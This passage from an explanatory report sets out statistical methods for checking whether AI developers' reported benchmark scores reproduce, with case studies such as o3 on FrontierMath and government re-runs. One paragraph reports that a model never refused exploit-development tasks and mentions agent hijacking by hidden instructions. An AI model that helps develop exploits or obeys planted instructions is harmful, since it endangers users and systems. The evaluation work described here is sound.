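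Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the reversals may reflect the graders' preference for whichever answer came first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 14 graders, supports this explanation. For GPT-4o-mini, one of Yagubyan's two graders, individual verdicts matched the majority 97.5% of the time on one set of questions and 93.9% on another. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 12.7% of the questions in the first set and 38.0% in the second. A checker can remove this problem by using the same order as the developer or by grading each pair in both orders.

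But the evidence on whether graders repeat their own judgements is mixed. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent grader gave the same judgement three times in a row on only 61.3% of the cases in one benchmark. A checker should probably re-score a few dozen saved answers to measure how consistent the particular grader and instructions are.

Agent and grader noise can combine to produce very large swings in scores. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings for their July 2026 audit, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. The benchmark has 95 tasks that require an agent to use outside tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

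In each run, the agent attempted the tasks from scratch. The grader then wrote new marking criteria for every task and applied them, so identical work could be graded more strictly the second time. Vaghasiya and colleagues did not separate the agent's variation from the grader's, which would have required grading one set of saved attempts repeatedly, first with fixed criteria and then with new ones.

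### Prediction noise and data noise

So far the questions have stayed the same, and the score has varied because the model or grader behaved differently. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation in a model's answers to a given question prediction noise. Data noise comes from using one set of questions when another equally good set would have given a different score. For a model's score A on a question x, with ε standing for the randomness in its answer:

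Var(A) = Varₓ(E_ε[A]) + Eₓ(Var_ε[A])

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

The data variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions. The prediction variance measures how unpredictable its answer to each question is, averaged over the questions.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 questions and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 50. Its expected score is 50%. The chance of solving each question is 0.4 away from that average, so the data variance is 0.4², or 0.16. The prediction variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the total variance is 0.25.

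The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited testing would give. Dividing each variance by the number of questions and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3 points from prediction noise and 4 points from data noise. Together they give 5 points rather than 7, because the variances are added before taking the square root. Averaging ten runs would cut the prediction noise from 3 points to about 1, but the 4 points of data noise would remain because every run uses the same questions.

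Data noise matters less when two models answer the same questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise in these comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. One exception was CRUXEval, a programming test, where data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2, though prediction noise was larger at 0.8.

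Averaging repeated runs therefore makes smaller differences between models detectable. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant if the comparison ignores which questions each model solved. Pairing the results by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

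A faithful re-run tests the same model on the same questions, so data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, cancels out and only the noise in the two runs remains. Data noise still matters for claims about how well the model does on research tasks in general. If the invented model's true score on these 200 tasks is 38%, it might score 41% on another 200 equally good tasks.

The formula also limits the prediction variance to at most p(1 − p) for a test marked right or wrong with an average score of p. If tasks vary independently, the standard error on LiveMCPBench is therefore at most √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points, even including the grader's randomness. The audit's figure of 5.4 points is slightly higher. With only 23 runs, the difference could be chance, but something that affected many tasks at once, such as a slow server, could also explain it.

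### What exact reproduction can mean

A checker can expect identical text only in a controlled installation. The installation needs the same weights, chips, software versions and number format as the original, with a working deterministic mode and a recorded seed for every request. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee, for example, does not cover a change of hardware or number format. For an agent test, every tool would also have to return the same results as in the original run. The developer has to plan for this in advance, because nobody can recreate the mix of other users' requests that shared a busy server with the original test.

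Exact reproduction, where possible, is a powerful check because the checker can regenerate the developer's transcripts word for word, which would make an altered answer stand out. But if a developer tried ten seeds and published the best result, rerunning that seed would give the same lucky score, so it is worth running several new seeds as well.

Most outside checkers will use the model through an API, where they can't control the hardware or how requests are batched. They can therefore count a result as reproduced only in the sense that the two scores agree within a stated range, which they have to choose before seeing the new score.

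## Deciding whether a re-run agrees with the reported score

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 74% of 500 questions correctly, and a checker who repeats the test gets 69%. Whether the checker should accept the 5-point gap depends on how far apart two honestly conducted runs would normally be. There are two common ways to calculate this, and they lead to opposite conclusions here.

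### One gap, two verdicts

For a test marked right or wrong, the usual standard error of a score p on n questions is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 1.96 percentage points for the 74% score and 2.07 for the 69% score. To compare two separately reported scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) takes the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.96² + 2.07²), or 2.85 points, so the 5-point gap is about 1.75 standard errors. The re-run passes because this is below the conventional limit of 1.96 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time.

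But this calculation treats the scores as coming from two different sets of questions, so it includes data noise. Both runs used the same 500 questions, so if the re-run is honest, only prediction noise can make the scores differ. Suppose the variance of the model's answers within a question averages 0.08. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.08 / 500), or 1.26 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 1.79 points. The gap is now about 2.8 standard errors, which would happen by chance in about one in 200 honest re-runs, so the re-run does not agree with the reported score.

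The second calculation is the right one for a faithful re-run. The first would accept any gap up to about 5.6 points, when the limit should be 3.5.

To estimate the variance within questions, the checker can run the test several times, calculate the sample variance for each question, and average these figures over all the questions. If the model solves a question in four of five runs, the sample variance for that question is 0.2, and if it solves the question every time, the variance is zero. Wang shows that this method is much more reliable than taking the standard deviation of the overall scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates based on the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of those based on individual questions.

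A figure of 0.08 is realistic. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.26 points in the overall score. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran agents repeatedly on 500 programming tasks, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, depending on the agent. At 1.8 points, the 5-point gap would be almost exactly at the limit, so the noise is worth measuring for the model in question.

### With and without results for each question

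If the developer shares its result for each question, the checker can use McNemar's test, which doesn't need repeated runs to estimate the noise. Suppose the developer's run got 53 questions right that the re-run got wrong, and the re-run got 28 right that the developer's run got wrong. If the runs differed only by chance, a question would be equally likely to flip in either direction, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √(53 + 28), or 9. The actual difference is 25, or 2.8 standard deviations.

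A paired test only works if the developer and whoever re-runs the evaluation both record which answer belongs to which question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept every individual outcome but did not link the outcomes across test conditions, so it could not run paired tests on 5,000 questions and had to compare averages from three runs.

If the developer publishes only a total, the checker can estimate the noise from its own repeats and assume that the developer's run was equally noisy. If the system card doesn't give the number of runs, the checker should assume one, which favors the developer. A checker who cannot do repeats has to use the first formula and should say that the formula is lenient.

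Both methods assume that answers to different questions vary independently, which would not hold if a slow server affected a whole run. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a useful precaution called a null test, which compares a model with itself. On one set of questions, two samples from the same setup differed significantly for 2 of 40 model setups, as a 5% false-alarm rate predicts. Scores for one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, though with 180 questions much of that could be ordinary prediction noise. A checker can run the null test on two different days before comparing results with the developer's score.

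### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

A checker may find no significant difference only because the re-run was too small. Suppose the developer reports 74% but the true score is 64%, and the checker re-runs only 50 questions. The new score has a standard error of almost 7 points, so it would have to differ from the reported score by more than about 13 points to be significant. The checker would miss the false score about two-thirds of the time. A checker who wanted to clear the developer could use ten questions and almost always find no significant difference.

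Replication projects in other sciences have counted inconclusive results as agreement. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, re-examined 15 findings of "no effect" from a large project that repeated cancer biology experiments. The project had counted 11 of them as successfully replicated because neither the original result nor the new one was statistically significant. When Pawel and colleagues tested whether both studies could rule out a sizeable effect, only four of the 15 findings passed, even with a generous definition of "sizeable", and the rest were inconclusive.

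### Equivalence testing

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on agreement. The checker first sets an equivalence margin, say 4 points, and then tries to reject two hypotheses:

- the true gap is 4 points or more in one direction
- the true gap is 4 points or more in the other direction

If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the checker concludes that the scores agree to within 4 points. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end, matching the 5% level of each test.

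With single runs on the 500 questions, the interval extends 1.645 × 1.79, or about 2.9 points, on each side of the observed gap:

| Re-run score (74% reported) | 90% interval for the gap | Conclusion with a 4-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 73.5% | −2.4 to 3.4 | Agreement |
| 72% | −0.9 to 4.9 | Inconclusive |
| 69% | 2.1 to 7.9 | A real gap, which may or may not exceed the margin |
| 66% | 5.1 to 10.9 | A gap larger than the margin |

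A re-run score of 72% would easily pass an ordinary significance test, but here it only means that the checker needs more data. In a large test, by contrast, a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the two languages for four models, but all the differences were under 5 points, well inside the benchmark's 10-point margin.

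### Choosing the margin

The margin should be smaller than any error that would change a decision based on the score. The invented model scored 38% against a threshold of 40%, and an understatement of 2 points would change a safety decision, so the margin has to be under 2 points in that direction. A margin of 5 points would do no harm for the model's mathematics score, which is 12 points ahead of the nearest rival's.

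*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies a 5-point margin by how little it would affect the choice of model. The eight models it compared belonged to one group, which was 30 to 48 points away from another group on the same measure, so a 5-point difference within the group would hardly affect anyone's choice. A test can also have too few questions to show agreement within the margin that matters. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses a 2-point margin for a set of 1,037 law school admission questions, but does not attempt an equivalence test on an official exam of 77 questions.

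Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that psychologists with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect their budget allows them to detect. This would be a bad rule for a checker, because the less the checker spent, the wider the margin would be and the more easily the scores would "agree". If the budget is too small to test for agreement within the margin that matters, the checker should report the result as inconclusive.

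The checker also has to set the margin before seeing the new score. Otherwise, they could widen it from 4 points to 6 so that a friend's reported score passes.

### When only one direction matters

If only one kind of error would benefit the developer, the checker can test in that direction alone, which lowers the limit from 1.96 standard errors to 1.645. The checker looks for a re-run score well below the reported one on a test of programming, and well above it on a test of a dangerous ability. Lakens describes a one-directional version of the equivalence test, which compares the gap with only one end of the margin.

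One-sided tests detect misreporting more easily, but they also give the checker another choice to abuse. In the 500-question example, the lenient calculation gave a gap of 1.75 standard errors, which passes a two-sided test but fails a one-sided one, so the checker should write down the direction along with the margin. A large gap in the harmless direction is still worth reporting, since it probably means someone made a mistake.

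### Small tests and scores near 0 or 100%

The usual formula for the standard error works badly when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. If a model fails all ten attempts to break into a simulated network, its measured success rate, p, is zero, and so is the standard error. A single success in the re-run would then seem to prove the reported score wrong.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. When none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% Wilson interval runs from zero to 1.96² / (n + 1.96²). With ten attempts, the upper end is 28%, so a re-run with one or two successes is compatible with the original result.

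The usual interval is also somewhat too narrow for less extreme scores. In simulations of 100-question tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that "95%" intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, were no better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items.

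With results for each question, the checker can avoid these approximations by counting the questions that flipped between right and wrong. Suppose the developer reports 20 out of 20 and the re-run gives 16. All four flips went from right to wrong. If flips were equally likely in either direction, all four would go the same way 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴), so even a 20-point gap isn't statistically significant on a test this small.

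### Related questions

Some tests include several questions about the same passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so these questions provide less independent evidence than the same number of questions about separate passages. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for this clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

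Shared passages matter less in a full re-run, because difficult passages are difficult in both runs and their effect cancels out. But they matter a lot if the checker repeats only part of the test. A sample of 300 questions from 30 passages could be little better than a sample of 30 questions. It is better to spread the sample over as many passages as possible, and to use the clustered formula if several questions still share a passage, though Bowyer and colleagues found that this formula becomes unreliable with few clusters.

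### Planning the number of questions and runs

Before paying for a re-run, the checker should work out its detection power, which is the probability that it exposes a result that was in fact misreported. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models. When both runs use the same model and the same questions, the term for data noise disappears, leaving:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v / D + v / C) / δ²

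Here n is the number of questions, v is the variance within questions, D and C are the numbers of runs by the developer and the checker, and δ is the gap to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the detection power at 80%. With v = 0.08, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,400 questions if each side runs the test once, or 280 if each side runs it five times.

If the number of questions is fixed, the same formula gives the smallest gap that the checker can expect to detect, which is 2.8 standard errors. An equivalence test needs slightly more, about 2.9 standard errors, to confirm agreement 80% of the time when the true gap is zero. For the 500 questions:

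| Developer's runs | Checker's runs | Gap detected 80% of the time | Smallest margin confirmed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 points | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 5 | 3.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 1 | 20 | 3.6 points | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |

If the developer ran the test only once, extra runs by the checker soon add little, because they can't reduce the random variation in the developer's result. Five runs by each side give a much better comparison than one by the developer and twenty by the checker. This is a good reason to ask developers to publish the average of several runs, along with the result of each.

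### Re-running a random subset of the questions

When a test has thousands of questions, a checker may want to repeat only some of them. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) calls a subset of questions reliable for a given gap between two models if it ranks models that far apart correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, a random subset was reliable only for models 20 points apart. Specialised methods of choosing questions did better at that size, but from about 250 questions random choice was roughly as good. With 500 questions from the harder MMLU-Pro, random subsets ranked models 2 points apart correctly more than 90% of the time.

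These results make subsets look better than they are for a checker. Ranking two models is easier than confirming one score, because an unusually hard subset lowers both models' scores and leaves their order alone. A guess would also be right half the time. When a checker compares a subset score with a published total, the luck of the draw counts in full:

variance of the gap = (1 − n/N) × d/n + v/n + v/N

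N is the number of questions in the full test, n is the number in the subset, and d is the data variance. For a test of 5,000 questions with a reported score of 74%, v = 0.08 and d = 0.11, single runs give:

| Questions re-run | Gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 50 | 17 points |
| 100 | 12 points |
| 250 | 8 points |
| 500 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |
| 5,000 | 1.6 points |

A re-run of 250 questions would therefore catch an invented score but not a slightly inflated one. Having the developer's results for the same 250 questions helps little in this case, lowering the 8 points to about 7. It removes the variation due to which questions were sampled, but the developer's prediction noise is larger on 250 questions than on 5,000.

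Random choice is also harder for a developer to predict than the specialised methods, which pick questions using older models' results.

### The best of several runs

A developer gains more by publishing its best run when the test is noisier. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the true score. This adds about 1.5 points on the 500-question test, and would add more than 6 on LiveMCPBench, whose scores varied much more from run to run.

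Models with the same best score can also differ greatly in reliability. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80 on one task, but Qwen's other runs varied so much that its best score was not reproducible.

Repeated re-runs show where the published score lies in the model's normal range, but they rarely prove anything about a single result. If a developer runs the test five times and reports only the best score, even a checker who has re-run it enough to know the model's average exactly would find the reported score more than 1.96 standard deviations too high only 12% of the time (1 − 0.975⁵). An honest single run is that high 2.5% of the time.

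Several results taken together can show that a developer published only its best runs, even if no single score looks suspicious. Suppose the checker repeats ten tests five times each and, for each test, divides the gap between the reported score and the re-run average by the standard deviation of the re-runs. For an honest developer, the ten figures should average about zero, with a standard error of 0.35. If the developer always published the best of five runs, they would average about 1.16, which is more than three standard errors above zero.

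### False alarms

Testing more results makes a false alarm more likely. When a checker re-runs 20 honest results from one developer and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. A checker who treated every failed test as misreporting would therefore wrongly accuse most honest developers.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The checker sorts the 20 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 20, or 0.25%. If it is below that, the checker compares the next with 0.05 / 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold. The 5-point gap from the 500-question example has a p-value of about 0.5%. That is strong evidence on its own, but among 20 results it might not be significant after the correction.

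The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Holm's. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75%, and so on, then flags every result up to the last one at or below its threshold. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%. It suits a private list of results to investigate, while Holm's method is better for a public accusation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, not only those the user wants to report. A checker should likewise include every re-run in the correction, even those that raised no concern.

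Inconclusive results will also be common. If each re-run has an 80% chance of confirming an honest score, the checker will fail to confirm an average of four out of 20 honest scores, and will confirm all 20 only about 1% of the time. The checker therefore must not use "not confirmed" to imply that a score is false.

### A staged rule

The checker can combine these methods by making the first test easy to fail and an accusation hard to reach:

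1. **Agree.** If the 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin, the checker reports agreement and stops.
2. **Repeat with more runs.** Otherwise, the checker runs the test again several times and judges the gap from the new runs alone, because the first one attracted attention by being unusual.
3. **Ask for the setup.** If the gap remains, the checker asks the developer for its logs, its results for each question and the number of runs, and looks for a difference in the model or the harness. If there is one, the checker corrects it and repeats the test.
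4. **Declare a discrepancy.** If the gap is still larger than the margin, and significant after correction for the number of results tested, the checker publishes it with the interval, the margin and the developer's explanation.

In the second stage, the checker should not keep adding runs until the answer looks right. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes running a test until the confidence interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out. That is much safer than stopping when the gap between the re-run and reported scores becomes statistically significant, because the width of the interval doesn't depend directly on whether the result favours the developer.

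In the invented case, the developer reported 38% on 200 tasks, and the first re-run gave 44%. With a within-task variance of 0.08, the 90% interval for the gap is 1.3 to 10.7 points, which does not fit within a 2-point margin. The checker runs the test ten more times and gets an average of 42%. The gap is now 4 points, or 1.9 standard errors. Because the checker is examining six results, the gap would need to be about 2.4 standard errors even in a one-sided test, so the checker cannot yet declare a discrepancy.

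The developer should apply the stricter security without waiting for the logs. The average of the ten new runs has a standard error of only 0.6 points, so the model is clearly above the 40% threshold on this test. The logs are needed to determine whether the developer also misreported its result, because the re-runs can't prove selective reporting. If the logs show a single run, the developer published an honest but unusually low score. If they show five runs and the developer published the lowest, it reported selectively.

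## What comparisons of reported and independent scores have found

Published comparisons are usually much simpler than this staged procedure. An outsider tests the model and compares the new score with the developer's, often without knowing how the developer ran its test. Some comparisons show almost perfect agreement, while others show gaps of 20 points.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, compared its own scores with reported ones on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers.

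| Model | Reported score | Epoch's score | Gap in points | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
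| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. However, the table includes self-reported scores from only seven developers. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

The test could easily have missed a moderately inflated score. With a standard error of 2.7 points, it flags only gaps of more than 5.3 points, so it would catch a 5-point inflation less than half the time. It would catch an inflation of about 7.6 points 80% of the time.

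Epoch treated each reported score as exact, although the developer's run is also noisy. This makes false alarms more likely, but none occurred. More seriously, Epoch's standard errors seem to consist mostly of data noise, which cancels out when Epoch and the developer use the same questions. Epoch runs most models 16 times on this test, and the prediction noise in a 16-run average cannot exceed 0.9 points.

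Maverick's 2.8-point gap could therefore be real. If the variance within questions was 0.08 and Meta ran the test once, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable. If Meta averaged 16 runs, it is almost four. (Maverick is also the model whose LMArena score came from a different version, but that doesn't tell us anything about this score.)

Comparing the models together is a more sensitive test. The seven self-reported scores average 1.1 points above Epoch's, with a standard error of 1.0 if the errors are independent, so the difference could easily be chance. But the errors may not be independent, because a weakness in Epoch's setup could lower every model's score. Epoch acknowledges that its analysis would not detect such a weakness.

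The comparison also left out a much larger disagreement because it included only each developer's best model. Anthropic reported 65% for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings but cannot identify them, because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

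Agreement can also be less independent than it looks. In a later article on why benchmarking is hard, Epoch AI explains that evaluators often have to experiment with outside companies' APIs until they can replicate a known score. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but an evaluator who stops once the scores match will find more agreement than one who never saw the developer's figure.

### Disagreement in the wider record

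Reuel and colleagues found much more disagreement in their database of AI test results. It contains 181 groups in which more than one organisation reported a score for the same model on the same metric. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. The share depends heavily on what counts as comparable, and falls to 7.2% for all model-benchmark pairs reported by more than one party.

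Neither figure shows that developers inflate their scores, because both include differences in either direction, and two outside organisations can get different scores. The 5% threshold also does not account for random variation. On a test with 30 questions and a within-question variance of 0.08, two honestly reported single runs would differ by more than 5 points about half the time.

The database's results differ from those in Epoch's table mostly because the kinds of test differ. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with few settings to get wrong, and Epoch ran all eight models itself. The database covers hundreds of benchmarks, including agent tests, which different organisations ran in different ways.

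Epoch measured how much the evaluation setup can change a score. On GPQA Diamond, changing the prompt and temperature moved the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss between 74% and 80%, though with only 198 questions that difference could be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. So reported scores can be accurate on a simple test even if half of the scores in a mixed collection differ from independent results.

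### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known gap is on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems that Epoch created. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored more than 25%, when most rivals scored around 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch published its own result of about 10%.

A gap of 15 points is too large to be due to chance. Even the lenient formula for separate sets of questions gives a standard error of 3.7 points for the difference, so the gap is about four standard errors.

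At the announcement, OpenAI's Mark Chen had attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power while answering. Dataconomy (2025) adds that OpenAI's published results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's 10%. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch, wrote that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each included two very different scores, and that Epoch did not know what the higher ones meant. He suggested extreme computing, tools, scaffolding or majority voting as possible explanations.

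The model had changed between the two tests. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of reasoning puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the December version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with more, while the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The drop was large, but OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so scores on FrontierMath may not have fallen as far.

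**The computing power and scaffold** probably differed too. OpenAI told ARC Prize that customers could not get as much computing power as the December version had used. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists more computing power and a stronger scaffold among the possible reasons for the gap. Epoch's own setup may also have lowered some models' scores. Epoch raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out of tokens.

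OpenAI and Epoch did not use all the same problems. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180, while Epoch used 290. This difference could explain only part of the gap between their scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If Epoch's set included those 45 and the model failed all the others, it would still have scored 15.5%.

The results for o3-mini suggest that OpenAI's setup was an important cause of the gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32% for that model and Epoch measured 11%. Glazer had the written reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run and described it as extremely long, with the model often catching its own mistakes. This is good evidence that OpenAI really ran the o3-mini test and gave the model a lot of computing power. The o3 score probably has a similar explanation.

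OpenAI's relationship with Epoch made some readers more suspicious. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch had not made this clear when o3 was announced. Access to the solutions does not show that OpenAI trained on them, and the released model's score of 10% suggests that it had not memorised many. But Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so another checker could not simply repeat the test.

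In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of the answers behind both the 25% and 10% scores may therefore have been marked incorrectly.

The fairest criticism of OpenAI is that it promoted a score its customers could not reproduce, without describing the setup well enough for anyone to understand why. There is no good evidence that it invented the score. An outsider could not check this by re-running the test on the released o3, which is a different model from the one that got the score.

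### Government re-runs in 2026

The US government's CAISI has since repeated some developers' evaluations of models with public weights. It downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, which removes most of the doubt about which model it is testing. The table compares scores from the developers' documents (Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* and *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026) with those in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

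| Model and test | Developer's score | CAISI's score and standard error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, GPQA Diamond | 91.2% | 91.4% ± 2.0 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 90.1% | 90.4% ± 2.1 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 80.6% | 73.6% ± 2.8 | +7.0 |

The GPQA scores are almost identical. CAISI also reproduced the reported result for GLM-5.2 on AIME 2026, a mathematics test. But it repeated these tests mainly to check that its own installation worked. If it had got a much lower score, it would presumably have looked for a bug on its own side first.

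The 7-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is 2.5 times CAISI's standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance. But CAISI warns that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. The gap is therefore weak evidence against DeepSeek's reported score.

A developer can also give a flattering picture without misstating any score. CAISI found that on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as leading US models released two months earlier. On the tests CAISI had chosen before seeing the results, the model was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. For example, V4 Pro scored 44% on a private software test where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Re-running the tests DeepSeek reported would not have revealed this difference.

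### Innocent explanations and fabrication

Several other gaps between reported and independent scores come from the independent evaluator's setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores rose significantly after Epoch upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits it used for the benchmark in February 2026.

Server errors can also make an outsider's score too low. When Epoch ran a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, server errors persisted on 21 of the 290 problems after at least ten retries each, and Epoch marked those problems wrong. Leaving out a developer's prompt can lower scores too. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had supplied for mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

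A score that appears in several places may also come from a single test. Türkoğlu found that 22 of 40 technical reports copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. Z.ai lists the same 90.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond that DeepSeek reported, so Z.ai may not have measured it independently.

None of these cases shows that a developer made up a result, and documented fabrications are hard to find. This is reassuring about public tests of released models, where an outsider could quickly expose an invented score. It is much weaker evidence about private tests and unreleased models, where a developer would have less reason to fear a check.

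### Few public re-runs of dangerous-capability tests

The results that outsiders have publicly repeated are mostly in science, mathematics and programming. Government institutes usually run their own tests of dangerous abilities. AISI's Zero Energy is one example, and CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark, to test how well another Chinese model, Kimi K3, writes exploits.

Sometimes the institute has no reported score to check. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyberattacks, safeguards or resistance to hijacking (in which hidden instructions take over an agent). CAISI tested all three and found that the model never refused ten tasks that involved developing an exploit. This is useful safety information, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai reports its own tests accurately.

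Outside evaluators sometimes have the model access they need to re-run a developer's tests. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI also tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do. If it had also had the developers' tasks and harnesses, it could probably have repeated some of their cyber results.

Outside evaluations are already common. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 reports by institutes, academics and other evaluators. It does not count how many reports repeated a developer's own test. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly linked a specific and proportionate response to the finding. Companies may have fixed some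 of these problems quietly, but a checker who publishes a discrepancy cannot count on a public explanation.

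## How journals check that published results can be reproduced

Academic journals have more leverage over their authors than an outside checker has over an AI company, because they can refuse to publish. Some leading journals in economics and political science use this power to require authors to hand over their data and analysis code. Before publication, someone runs the code and compares the output with the numbers in the article. Most of these journals have a data editor, who enforces the rules on sharing and organises the checks.

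A result is computationally reproducible if the original data and code produce it again. This is a modest standard, since it requires no new data or repeated experiments, but economics papers have often failed it. *Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2023) describes an early check, from 1986, of the first 54 studies under one journal's data policy. Only eight had enough material submitted to attempt a reproduction, and the researchers could reproduce only four of those without major problems.

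### The American Economic Association's procedure

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the *American Economic Review* and several other journals, appointed Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University as its first data editor in 2018. The main steps appear in the AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* and in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022):

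1. When submitting a paper, the author tells the journal about anything that prevents publication of the data.
2. After peer review, the editor accepts the paper conditionally, and the author sends in the data, the code and a file explaining how to use them.
3. A trained student runs the code, compares the output with the paper, and checks that the author has documented where the data came from.
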